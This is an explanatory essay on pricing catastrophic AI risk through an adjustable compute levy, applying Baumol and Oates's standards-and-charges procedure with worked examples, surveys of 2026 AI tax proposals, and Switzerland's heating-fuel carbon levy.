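# Setting an AI levy by adjusting it to an observable target instead of estimating damages

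## Why the harm from advanced AI is hard to tax at its true cost

An adjustable levy on artificial intelligence is a tax on AI development whose rate a government raises or lowers until a measured quantity, such as the growth of the computing power that companies put into their largest models, reaches a chosen level. The method comes from environmental economics, where William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed it in 1971 for pollution. Governments could measure smoke but seldom knew what it cost the people who breathed it. An older method, which is better in theory, is to work out the cost of the harm and set the tax equal to it.

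Companies that build the most capable AI models may be putting a risk of catastrophe on people who receive nothing for bearing it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers disasters such as the loss of human control over AI systems, or someone using AI to develop a biological weapon that kills a large part of a population. Whether the older method can work for advanced AI depends on whether anyone can work out how large a tax on that risk should be.

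### Taxing a harm of known size

Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning that it falls on others and the person or firm causing it does not pay it. Faivre and Cen trace the usual remedy to the English economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out such costs and that a tax can add them. A Pigouvian tax is a tax per unit of an activity, set equal to the marginal damage, which is the harm that one more unit does to others.

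Suppose a dye plant dirties the washing of the town around it. The plant earns $50 on the first tonne it makes in a day, $40 on the second, then $30, $20 and $10, and every tonne does $25 of damage. With no tax, the plant makes all five tonnes. It earns $150 and does $125 of damage, so the plant and the town together gain $25. If the plant is taxed $25 a tonne, the fourth and fifth tonnes earn less than the tax, so it stops at three. It then earns $120 before tax and does $75 of damage, and the joint gain rises to $45.

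Nobody had to tell the plant how much to make, but the government did have to know the $25. At a tax of $5 the plant keeps making five tonnes, and at $60 it shuts and the whole $45 is lost.

The tax base is what the levy is charged on, such as each tonne of coal. The target measure is the observed quantity that a government compares with its target to decide whether to raise or lower the levy. The two can differ. For example, a town could tax coal by the tonne and adjust the rate according to the soot in its air. For AI, one obvious candidate for the tax base is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because these operations require chips and electricity that an inspector can count.

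### From a probability to a rate

In the case of the dye plant, somebody can go round the town and add up the laundry bills. The marginal damage of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is a different kind of quantity. It is the product of two factors:

marginal damage = (change in the probability of disaster from one more unit of activity) × (loss if the disaster happens)

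No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate the first factor. The second depends on whose lives count and at what value. Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk as an externality, but they call the capability, the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative".

Even the total existential risk from AI is in dispute. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. His own baseline is 1 per cent over the next decade or so. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, uses 75 per cent in a worked example of development at full speed. Even an agreed total would not be enough to set the tax, which depends on how much the risk changes as the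 amount of compute changes.

The following example illustrates how this affects the rate, but it is not an estimate. The compute figures are invented round numbers, while those for risk and loss stay within the range that economists and AI researchers use. Suppose that companies will put 10³⁰ FLOP into frontier training over the coming decade, or a million units of 10²⁴ FLOP, each costing $1 million. Let R be the probability of catastrophe over the decade, and let e be the percentage by which R falls when compute falls by 1%. A 1% cut removes 10,000 units and lowers the probability by e% of R, so each unit adds e × R ÷ 1,000,000 to the probability. The Pigouvian tax per unit is that increase multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe.

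| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, R | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of the risk to compute, e | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lives counted | 300 million | 300 million | 8 billion |
| Value per life | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tax per 10²⁴ FLOP | $150,000 | $15 million | $8 billion |
| Tax as a multiple of the price | 0.15 | 15 | 8,000 |

The lowest rate amounts to a sales tax, which a company would pay, while the highest is effectively a ban. They differ by a factor of more than 50,000, even though all the inputs are plausible. A finance ministry couldn't use the middle column as a best guess, because it also depends on a value of e that nobody has measured.

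That sensitivity is the least certain number, because even its sign is debatable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI labs through a "takeoff period", which runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Under the model's assumptions, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. That rule counts only what the labs stand to lose, so losses to everyone else are additional.

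So far this is a textbook externality. The difficulty comes from the danger itself, which has two sources in the model. Using an AI system of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step up. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. Slower development gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before each step, but it also means more months at each dangerous level, so it can lower or raise the total risk. Gan finds that it raises the risk if all the danger comes from the monthly source, at a constant rate, and safety knowledge grows with calendar time. In that case, the correct Pigouvian policy would be to subsidize speed rather than tax it. This result depends on the model's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

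In the model's baseline, moving compute into capability research raises the probability of catastrophe, as expected. Moving one more percentage point of the labs' compute brings the end of the period 0.11 months closer. One more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard over the whole period by 0.083, so the shift in compute adds about 0.009 to it. Because the probability of catastrophe is already 75 per cent, only a quarter of that extra hazard becomes extra probability, or about 0.2 percentage points.

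A Pigouvian tax requires this kind of number. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Other inputs are assumptions, and Gan fits another input so that the racing labs choose the research share given in the scenario. The paper presents the result as a scenario and does not claim to estimate the risk. Someone who started from different judgments would get a different tax, and no observation available today could settle who was right.

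A single tax rate might not be enough even if it were correct, because AI companies disagree about the risk. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites a 2023 result by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

### What economists can put a price on

Some economists would reply that it is too early to give up on estimating the damages. Governments put money values on small risks of death whenever they write safety rules, and the risk of a catastrophe includes a risk of death.

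The standard way to price a risk of death is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. American agencies use figures of about that size or higher. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the $10 million figure to calculate that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 a person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger falls in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading that sum over the period comes to 5 or 10 per cent of income a year. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

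How much society should spend depends on how well spending reduces the risk, as well as on willingness to pay. In the model, society spends on reducing the risk until the safety bought by the last dollar is worth just as much as the consumption given up. The ratio of spending to consumption then equals the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent, multiplied by the size of the risk and by the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 per cent.

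The full model gives higher numbers. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 per cent at the baseline values and 8.3 per cent at half the baseline risk. If society also gives some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, the share is 29.5 per cent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the average share was 8.1 per cent. But in a third of the runs the right amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is enough to make the amount zero when the other inputs stay at their baseline.

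Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, the planner in their baseline would go ahead only if the one-off chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 per cent. If nobody can stop AI development, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the danger, even for risk estimates at the bottom of the range among AI experts. Jones (2024), however, found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

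This work answers the objection that a catastrophe is too strange to have a price. It also makes a strong case that current spending on safety is too low, unless the risk is tiny or nothing can be done about it. It provides a defensible range for the loss, which is the second factor in the tax formula.

Jones's estimate does not help with the first factor. He takes it as given that companies will develop AI, and asks how the risk falls as society spends more on reducing it. Setting a levy on compute requires knowing how the risk rises as companies train more, which cannot be worked out from his answer. He also assumes how effective the spending would be. In his simulations, the share of the avoidable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate can be anything from 0 to 99 per cent, with every value equally likely. A government that accepted the 8 per cent could raise the money through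 income tax and still not know the right charge per FLOP. Jones does not set a charge either. He writes that the labs' actions carry huge externalities, and ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research.

### The AI taxes on the table in 2026

Legislators are already acting without waiting for the economists, though most are trying to solve other problems, and much of the activity concerns jobs. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a tax on tokens, the units of data that an AI model processes (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wanted one to fund apprenticeships. In August, Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Revenue from such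 a token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would draw on technology companies' profits to deal with job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how a token tax could work. The tax would add a percentage to the provider's bill, so a 10 per cent rate would add ten cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. It would apply only to final consumers' use, which spares companies that buy AI services as an input. Cloud providers would check the token counts, because the company that runs a model can misreport them. The paper addresses the risks of shrinking tax revenue, lower living standards, citizens losing their influence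 over government, and inequality between countries. It does not cover catastrophes such as a runaway model or an engineered plague.

Other proposals focus on data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy they use. The white paper on data-centre taxation from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), where Senator Ron Wyden is the senior Democrat, proposes withdrawing existing investment incentives and raising new revenue to address higher energy prices, drained local resources and upheaval at work. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The Pigouvian approach has a fair chance of working here, because utilities meter the electricity and the cost of a new substation can be calculated.

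*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes ten taxes on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products. The other 14 cover chips, data, automation and general tax reform. The summary lists their purposes as raising public revenue, securing a fair contribution from the companies, compensating local communities for the burden on them, reducing layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power. The list does not include reducing the risk of catastrophe. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, also reviews the options. Gordon and Patel had already complained, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, that the discussion jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they were trying to achieve.

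*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a charge on the FLOPs each company uses among possible Pigouvian taxes, but that charge is meant to penalise inefficient computing. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood prefer taxes on AI services, arguing that a compute tax would discourage data centre construction. Someone who wants to slow frontier development might see that effect as the purpose of the tax.

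Faivre and Cen have done the most to match each harm with a tax. For strain on water and electricity supplies, they consider excise taxes on both, or a sales tax on AI services or data-centre computing. For lost payroll taxes, they weigh a reformed payroll tax against taxes on profits or on companies' use of AI. They doubt that taxes should be used to address privacy loss and discrimination, because taxing a rights violation suggests that some amount of it is acceptable. For the dangers of large models, including catastrophe, they suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits.

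Faivre and Cen's paper gives the most careful account of how to fit taxes to harms, but for catastrophic risk it ends up with a windfall tax. Such a tax takes money from the companies that gain most and, as they point out, does not price any particular harm at the margin. A lab that doubled its training compute without increasing its profits would owe nothing more for the added danger. They also consider making liability depend on training compute or model size, but object that firms would restructure to stay just under the cutoff.

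None of the proposals described here adjusts its rate to a measured level of risk. A token tax whose rate rose with unemployment would track the labour market, which may be calm while the danger grows. The nearest thing to a risk target comes from outside tax policy. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to limit the existential risk that each frontier company may incur in a month, for example to 1 per cent, as judged by outside assessors. But this is a hard cap, which a company may not legally exceed even by paying. It also relies on the assessors' opinion of the same probability that makes the Pigouvian rate so hard to find.

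Faivre and Cen conclude that any AI tax would have to be "carefully designed, targeted, and iteratively adjusted", but they do not say which measurement should trigger a change in the rate, how large the change should be or who should make it. Baumol and Oates had proposed a rule for such adjustments to pollution taxes 55 years earlier.

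## Baumol and Oates's procedure of 1971

*The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, by the Princeton economists Baumol and Oates (1971), takes most of its examples from rivers polluted by factory waste and cities polluted by smoke. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, traces their proposal to a stand-off between American lawmakers and economists. Lawmakers preferred to set limits for each polluter. Economists thought this wasteful and recommended Pigouvian taxes instead, but nobody could calculate them.

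### Why the correct tax is out of reach

Part of the difficulty, as with AI, is valuing the damage. Many factories pollute a city's air and many people breathe it, and much of the harm is to health or to the look of a place, which have no market price. Baumol and Oates admired Allen Kneese and Blair Bower's early attempts to value the damage from polluted waterways, but they did not expect estimates for the whole economy in the foreseeable future.

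Even a government that could value today's damage would have the wrong number. A Pigouvian tax has to equal the marginal damage at the best level of pollution, after firms have adjusted. In Baumol and Oates's example, one more unit of a factory's output now does 50 cents of damage, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had suitable smoke-control equipment. The correct tax is 20 cents. At 50 cents, the factory would go on cutting its smoke after the last cut had come to cost more than the harm it avoided. (The dye plant in the earlier example did $25 of damage with every tonne, so this problem did not arise.)

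Baumol and Oates doubted that a government could always find the right tax, even in theory, by setting it equal to the current marginal damage, measuring the damage again and resetting the tax to match. Suppose that a town's factories emit 50 tonnes of smoke a day without a tax, and 1.5 tonnes less for every cent of tax per tonne. Suppose also that the marginal damage in cents equals the number of tonnes emitted. The right tax is 20 cents, because it would bring emissions down to 20 tonnes, where the marginal damage is also 20 cents. But if the government starts by charging for the current damage, it sets the tax at 50 cents and the factories stop emitting smoke altogether. The marginal damage is now zero, so the government drops the tax, emissions return to 50 tonnes and the cycle repeats.

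Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, quote Baumol and Oates's doubt as if it applied to the method recommended in the 1971 paper. Baumol and Oates expressed it only about taxes adjusted to measured damage.

### The procedure

Baumol and Oates's alternative, the standards-and-charges procedure, works like this for a river:

1. The government chooses a standard, such as a minimum level of dissolved oxygen in the water for 99 per cent of the time.
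2. It charges every polluter for its waste on the same schedule. The rate per gallon can depend on how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays.
3. It measures the river. If the water falls short of the standard, the government raises the charge and measures again.
4. If meeting the standard turns out to be unexpectedly cheap, it considers a stricter one.

Here the tax base is the waste that each factory discharges, and the target measure is the oxygen in the river. The government needs to measure both, but it does not need to know how much dirty water harms the people downstream or what it costs each factory to clean up.

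Baumol and Oates note that a government would reach the Pigouvian result in the last step if it tightened the standard whenever it correctly judged a further improvement to be worth more than its cost, at least if there is only one best outcome. It would need to know only whether the improvement's value exceeded its cost, which is easier than knowing either amount.

The decision-maker has to set the standard before the procedure can be used. Baumol and Oates call their standards "somewhat arbitrary" and describe them as the decision-maker's subjective view of what a reasonable quality of life requires. In their defence, they point out that governments also choose the amount of nearly every public good through politics, because no market reveals the right amount. Berta sees this as a deliberate division of labour in which politicians decide how much pollution to allow and economists work out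 how to reach that level at low cost. In a 1972 passage that Berta quotes, Baumol admitted that the approach "sweeps those difficulties under the rug", but he thought that doing nothing while waiting for the perfect answer could be worse.

For AI, this procedure would take the least certain numbers out of the calculation of the rate. A finance ministry could raise a levy on training compute until the chosen measure reached its target, without knowing whether the marginal damage of 10²⁴ FLOP was $150,000 or $8 billion. The people choosing the target would still have to judge the danger, and those who disagree about the tax would presumably disagree about the target too, but they would at least be arguing about a quantity that an inspector can check.

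### Why a uniform charge is the cheapest way to the standard

A uniform charge meets the standard at the lowest total cost, even if the standard is arbitrary. Kneese, Bower and others had suggested this in the 1960s, and Berta credits Baumol and Oates with the first formal proof.

Take a group of plants whose output is fixed. Let Cᵢ(zᵢ) be the least that plant i can spend on labour, fuel, equipment and other inputs while making its output and discharging zᵢ units of waste. A plant that discharges less has to spend more. The government wants total waste to be Z, so the cheapest arrangement is the solution to this problem:

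minimise C₁(z₁) + C₂(z₂) + … subject to z₁ + z₂ + … = Z

The standard way to solve it is to put a price, λ, on the ceiling and minimise total input cost plus λ × (total waste − Z). Setting the derivative for each plant to zero gives

−Cᵢ′(zᵢ) = λ for every plant

The left-hand side is the plant's marginal cost of cutting waste, the extra cost of removing one more unit. This cost is therefore the same at every plant in the cheapest arrangement. If it were $10 at one plant and $100 at another, having the first remove one more unit and the second one fewer would save $90. The number λ is the shadow price of the ceiling, the total amount the plants would save if the ceiling were one unit higher.

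Now remove the ceiling and charge each plant t per unit of waste. Plant i chooses zᵢ to minimise Cᵢ(zᵢ) + t × zᵢ, so it cuts until

−Cᵢ′(zᵢ) = t

This is the same condition, with t in place of λ. A charge that reduces total waste to Z therefore equals the shadow price, and the plants find the cheapest way to reach Z on their own.

Equal marginal costs are necessary for the lowest total cost but do not always guarantee it, so Baumol and Oates also assume that the production functions have the usual curvature. A shorter argument avoids this assumption. Suppose a charge of t per unit of waste has brought total waste to Z. Each plant has chosen the waste level that minimizes its input cost plus its charge, so total input cost plus t × Z is no higher than under any other way of reaching Z. Since t × Z is the same in every case, total input cost is also no higher.

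The theorem can hold for firms that seek growth or market share instead of profit, as long as they produce their output at the lowest cost. This description suits AI companies rather well. The theorem does not require perfect competition either, but firms must not be able to influence the prices of their inputs, which is less plausible for the largest buyers of AI chips. They must also take the charge as given, which is doubtful when only a few firms pay it.

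Baumol and Oates illustrate the saving with two factories, one of which can cut its smoke at a tenth of the other's marginal cost. Suppose each emits 100 units of smoke and the government wants to remove 100 units in total. The cheaper factory's marginal cost is $1 after it cuts one unit, $2 after two and so on. The other's is $10, $20 and so on. The government can meet its target by ordering each factory to cut 50 units or by charging both about $91 for each unit they emit.

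| | Equal cuts | Uniform charge |
|---|---|---|
| Units cut by the cheap plant | 50 | 91 |
| Units cut by the costly plant | 50 | 9 |
| Cost of cutting, cheap plant | $1,250 | $4,132 |
| Cost of cutting, costly plant | $12,500 | $413 |
| Total cost of cutting | $13,750 | $4,545 |
| Charges paid to the government | $0 | $9,091 |

The charge removes the same amount of smoke for a third of the cost. A regulator could have ordered cuts of 91 and 9 directly, but would have needed to know both plants' costs.

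The last row helps explain why firms often oppose such charges. The $9,091 is not a cost to society, because the government can spend it on something else, but the plants still pay it. Together they spend almost as much as they would under equal cuts, and the cheap plant's bill rises from $1,250 to nearly $5,000. Bohm and Russell (1985), in *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Policy Instruments*, note that charge payments can easily double what a polluter spends to reach a given level of emissions.

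The savings depend on how much the polluters' costs differ. Baumol and Oates cite one case from Kneese and Bower in which uniform charges would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. Berta reports that Kneese and Bower claimed savings of the same size for the Delaware estuary. Both figures come from calculations, since no American river had such a charge.

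### When the adjustments settle down

Baumol and Oates say little about how far a government should raise the charge when polluters miss the standard. The simplest rule is to raise it in proportion to the excess emissions. Karp and Livernois (1994) analysed such a rule in *Using Automatic Tax Changes to Control Pollution Emissions*.

Suppose that emissions, z, fall in a straight line as the charge, t, rises:

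z = a − bt

Here a is what firms emit with no charge, and b is the fall in emissions for each extra dollar. If the standard is S, the rule is

new charge = t + k(z − S)

where the government chooses k. Let t* be the charge that exactly meets the standard, so that S = a − bt*. Then the excess, z − S, equals −b(t − t*), and putting this into the rule gives

new charge − t* = (1 − kb) × (t − t*)

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so kb must be between 0 and 2.

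For example, suppose emissions are 100 − 2t, where t is the charge in dollars, and the standard is 60. A charge of $20 meets the standard exactly. The table gives the charge in each round for four values of k.

| Round | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $10 | $20 | $36 | $40 |
| 3 | $15 | $20 | $7.20 | $0 |
| 4 | $17.50 | $20 | $30.24 | $40 |
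| 5 | $18.75 | $20 | $11.81 | $0 |

With k at 0.25, the charge rises gradually toward $20 and never overshoots. At 0.5, it happens to reach $20 in one step. At 0.9, it swings above and below $20 by less each time until it settles there, and at 1 it keeps swinging indefinitely.

At first the government does not know b, so it cannot tell whether its k is small enough. A small k always works eventually, but it lets polluters exceed the standard for longer. The government can also learn from how polluters respond to the charge. In the first column, a charge of $10 reduces emissions from 100 to 80, which shows that each dollar of the charge removes two units. If the response is a straight line, the government can then go directly to $20. Baumol and Oates expected something like this when they wrote that experience would soon let the authorities estimate the right rates.

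Vossler and colleagues tested the proportional rule in a laboratory, with 160 students acting as polluting firms. They varied the starting rate, the speed of adjustment and whether each firm was taxed on its own emissions or the whole group's. In the later rounds of every version, average emissions matched the standard. The tax rates were less predictable, partly because a firm can gain by making extra cuts now to lower its future rate. The students did not have to build anything to cut emissions, so the result is encouraging about the rule's arithmetic but weaker evidence of how the rule would work in industry.

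The calculation also assumes that a and b stay constant. If firms would emit more every year without a charge, a rate that was right last year is too low this year. This matters for AI because frontier training compute grows. *Nonlinear Effluent Charges* describes an early scheme that adjusts the charge repeatedly and allows for a changing target and for polluters who respond late.

### Where the authors would use it

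Baumol and Oates recommend the procedure only for some externalities. They call standards a blunt instrument that governments should use sparingly, because the lack of information that makes a standard necessary also makes its consequences uncertain.

Baumol and Oates judge whether a standard is likely to help by graphing social welfare against the amount of the harmful activity. If the line falls steeply over most of the relevant range, a government can be fairly confident that reducing the activity will help, even without knowing the line's exact shape. If the line falls only gently, the gain may not cover the cost of the added government administration. If it rises before it falls, a standard may push the activity below its best level and leave people worse off.

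Anyone applying the procedure to AI has to claim that the line falls steeply. If slower development raised the total risk, as it does in one version of Gan's model, a levy that met its target exactly would do harm.

Baumol and Oates also wanted reductions to be fairly cheap. They had some evidence of this for water pollution, because factories could often recycle and reuse their waste at "surprisingly modest cost", and they pointed to the management of the Ruhr in Germany. When the harm was serious and reductions were cheap, they thought it "perverse perfectionism" to reject a standard only because it was not optimal. It is hard to say whether reducing frontier training would be similarly cheap. An AI company can't recycle its FLOP, and the main loss from using fewer may be that the benefits of better models arrive later or not at all.

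Baumol and Oates compare their procedure to monetary and fiscal policy as evidence that officials could run it. Governments and central banks choose an acceptable level of inflation or unemployment, then adjust the supply of money and credit, public spending and tax rates when the economy misses it. They do this without telling individual firms what to charge or whom to hire. The comparison is good because nobody calculates the marginal damage of inflation before changing monetary policy. But Baumol and Oates made it in 1971, at the start of a decade of high inflation, so it is better evidence that governments will use this method than that they will hit their targets.

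In *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, Oates and Baumol (1975) still find the case for charges "very compelling" if the government has enough time to adjust them until polluters respond as it wants. They worry that nobody can accurately predict how polluters will respond to a given charge or how long they will take. When still air traps smoke over a city, the authorities have to ban incinerators or restrict driving that day, and cannot wait to see what a higher charge does.

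A river can absorb waste up to a certain load, beyond which its oxygen may run out. If the government knows roughly where this threshold is, Oates and Baumol favour a hybrid, in which each polluter has a quota it may never exceed and also pays a charge that gives it a reason to stay well below the quota. They add that outright prohibition may be best for poisons that accumulate, such as DDT, and that charges may work poorly on a few powerful firms that can pass the cost on to customers. On their reasoning, a danger that began abruptly at some level of AI capability would call for a limit as well as a charge.

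### Long-lived plants and several standards

In the table of charges above, firms respond to a new rate at once and can undo their response just as quickly. Real firms, however, buy equipment that lasts for decades. Baumol and Oates proposed that governments warn firms of likely rate changes so that the firms could build flexible plants, though flexibility also costs money.

Bohm and Russell put the objection more strongly. They agree that a government with a single standard can find the right charge by trial and error, because it can see the result of each trial and never has to measure anyone's costs. But investment comes in large steps and is partly irreversible, so each error is costly, and finding the right charge after several attempts is more expensive than setting it correctly at the start.

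Delay makes errors more likely. In the same example with k at 0.25, suppose firms respond to last year's charge. The charge now goes 0, 10, 20, 25, 25, 22.50, 20, passing the right level before it settles. The government also has to adjust the charge more cautiously, since kb must now stay below 1 instead of 2. In the years at $25, a firm may buy equipment that saves a unit of emissions for $24, and will regret it when the charge returns to $20. Starting low and moving slowly avoids most of this waste, but leaves the river dirty for longer.

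Bohm and Russell's other objection concerns places with more than one standard. The least-cost theorem is about total emissions. If the standard instead applies to the air at a monitoring station, a tonne from a factory next door matters more than a tonne from the far side of town, but a uniform charge is the same for both.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a unit emitted by the cheap plant now adds only a tenth as much to pollution at the monitor as a unit from the costly plant, and the government wants to halve pollution there. Equal cuts of 50 units still cost $13,750. A uniform charge has to rise to $450 a unit, which leads the cheap plant to stop emitting and the costly plant to cut 45 units. These cuts cost $15,125 in total, so the charge is now the more expensive method.

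Bohm and Russell describe a model of the Philadelphia region that gave similar results. For airborne particles, a uniform charge met the standard at a lower cost than equal percentage cuts, as it did in a model of St. Louis. For sulphur dioxide in Philadelphia, the uniform charge cost more. Oil refineries, for which further cuts were very expensive, were close to the monitor that mattered most, while homes and shops with cheaper ways to cut emissions were farther away.

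With one monitor, a government can fix this by setting each plant's charge in proportion to the plant's effect on the monitor's reading, then raising or lowering all the charges together. With several monitors, the right proportions depend on how much each standard costs to meet, which the government does not know. Bohm and Russell concluded that trial and error could find charges that met all the standards, but generally not the set that did so at the lowest cost. Ten polluters with three possible levels of emissions each have more than 59,000 possible combinations. Anyone who adjusted an AI levy to meet targets on several measures at once would face the same difficulty.

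This remained the accepted view until Ermoliev, Klaassen and Nentjes (1996), in *Adaptive Cost-Effective Ambient Charges under Incomplete Information*, proved it wrong. Their solution is to give every monitor a price of its own. After each round, the government changes the price at each monitor according to the excess pollution there:

new price = old price + step × (measured pollution − standard), or zero if that is negative

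A plant's charge per unit is the sum of the monitors' prices, each multiplied by the amount that one unit of the plant's emissions adds at that monitor. This applies the earlier proportional rule to each monitor separately. The government has to know how pollution travels but not how much it costs to cut.

Ermoliev and colleagues prove that the charges converge on the cheapest set if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, for example 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These steps shrink fast enough for the swings to die out, but their sum grows without limit, so the charges can still move as far as they need to. Shrinking steps also remove the need to guess a safe value of k in advance.

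They tested the method in a computer simulation of ammonia, a cause of acid rain that comes mainly from livestock and fertiliser. The polluters were the Netherlands and six other countries, and the standards applied to four squares of Dutch territory, each 150 kilometres across. The simulated government started with no charges and came close to the cheapest solution after 12 rounds, but along the way the charge for Belgium jumped to 1,596,000 Deutschmarks a tonne before falling gradually to 72,000. When the government started with a rough positive price for the two squares that needed cuts, it needed only seven rounds and the charges fluctuated much less.

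No government could charge Belgian farmers 22 times the right amount while it searched for the right charge. Ermoliev and colleagues therefore suggest a learning stage before anyone builds anything. The government announces a set of charges, each polluter replies with the emissions it would choose, and the government adjusts the charges and asks again. Nobody has to pay until the answers settle. This deals with Bohm and Russell's point about irreversible investment, provided that the polluters tell the truth. A polluter can help to keep the charge low by promising large cuts at a low charge. Ermoliev and colleagues propose penalties for polluters who later emit more than they said, but they assume honest answers in their proof and leave the conditions under which polluters would lie to future research.

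The 1996 paper settles the mathematical dispute in favour of Baumol and Oates's approach, but the practical dispute is still open because real polluters have reasons to mislead and can do so after the learning stage as well as during it.

Caffera and Chávez, in *Achieving an Environmental Target with an Emissions Tax under Incomplete Enforcement*, study what happens when the government adjusts the charge according to the emissions that firms report. Their example is Colombia, which introduced a fee on waste water in 1997. The environment ministry sets an initial fee for each river basin and pollutant, and the regional authority and the firms agree on a target for total discharges. Every six months, the fee changes according to the gap between reported discharges and the target.

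If enforcement is weak, such a rule stops raising the charge too early. In the example with emissions of 100 − 2t and a standard of 60, suppose firms hide 15 units. The charge then stops rising at $12.50, when reported emissions reach 60 but real emissions are still 75. A higher charge also makes hiding more profitable, which widens the gap between reported and real emissions.

Caffera and Chávez think a regulator can correct for unreported emissions with information it already has. In their model, a firm hides emissions until the expected fine for hiding one more unit equals the charge it would avoid. A regulator that knows its own fines and the odds of an audit can work out the hidden amount, add it to the reported emissions and adjust the charge based on the true total. The correction depends on firms knowing those odds and calculating as the model assumes.

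## Switzerland's carbon levy, which rises when emissions miss their target

Switzerland has charged for the carbon in heating fuels since 2008, under rules close to the standards-and-charges procedure. Until 2022, the rate rose each time a test showed that emissions from those fuels had missed their target.

In June 2005 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, decided on a levy of 35 francs (CHF 35) per tonne of carbon dioxide. Parliament deliberated until March 2007 and then adopted three steps, each depending on a missed target. According to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007), the rate would be CHF 12 from 2008 if emissions in 2006 were less than 6 per cent below their 1990 level, CHF 24 from 2009 if the cut in 2007 was less than 10 per cent, and CHF 36 from 2010 if the cut in 2008 was less than 13.5 per cent. Emissions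 in 2006 were 4.6 per cent below the 1990 level, so the levy began in January 2008. It added about 3 centimes to the price of a litre of heating oil.

The tax base is the carbon in heating oil, gas and coal, and the target measure is these fuels' annual carbon dioxide emissions as a percentage of the 1990 level. Officials can calculate both from fuel sales, without measuring emissions directly. The levy does not cover petrol or diesel.

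The government now returns two thirds of the revenue to residents and businesses, however much fuel they use, and spends the rest on cleaner buildings and technology (Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, *CO₂ levy*, 2025). In 2021, when the rate was CHF 96, each resident received CHF 87. A family of four that burned 2,000 litres of oil that year paid about CHF 480 in levy and got CHF 348 back. A similar family with a heat pump also got CHF 348 but paid no levy.

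### The triggers

The *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011), translated on the legal website droit-bilingue.ch, is the legal basis for the later steps. It set the rate at CHF 36 and allowed the Federal Council to raise it to at most CHF 120 if heating fuels missed their interim targets. The Federal Council then committed itself to a schedule in the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012), available on the same website.

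| Increase on 1 January | Year measured | Emissions, as a share of 1990 | New rate per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2012 | above 79% | CHF 60 |
| 2016 | 2014 | above 76% | CHF 72 |
| 2016 | 2014 | above 78% | CHF 84 |
| 2018 | 2016 | above 73% | CHF 96 |
| 2018 | 2016 | above 76% | CHF 120 |
| 2022 | 2020 | above 67% | CHF 120 |

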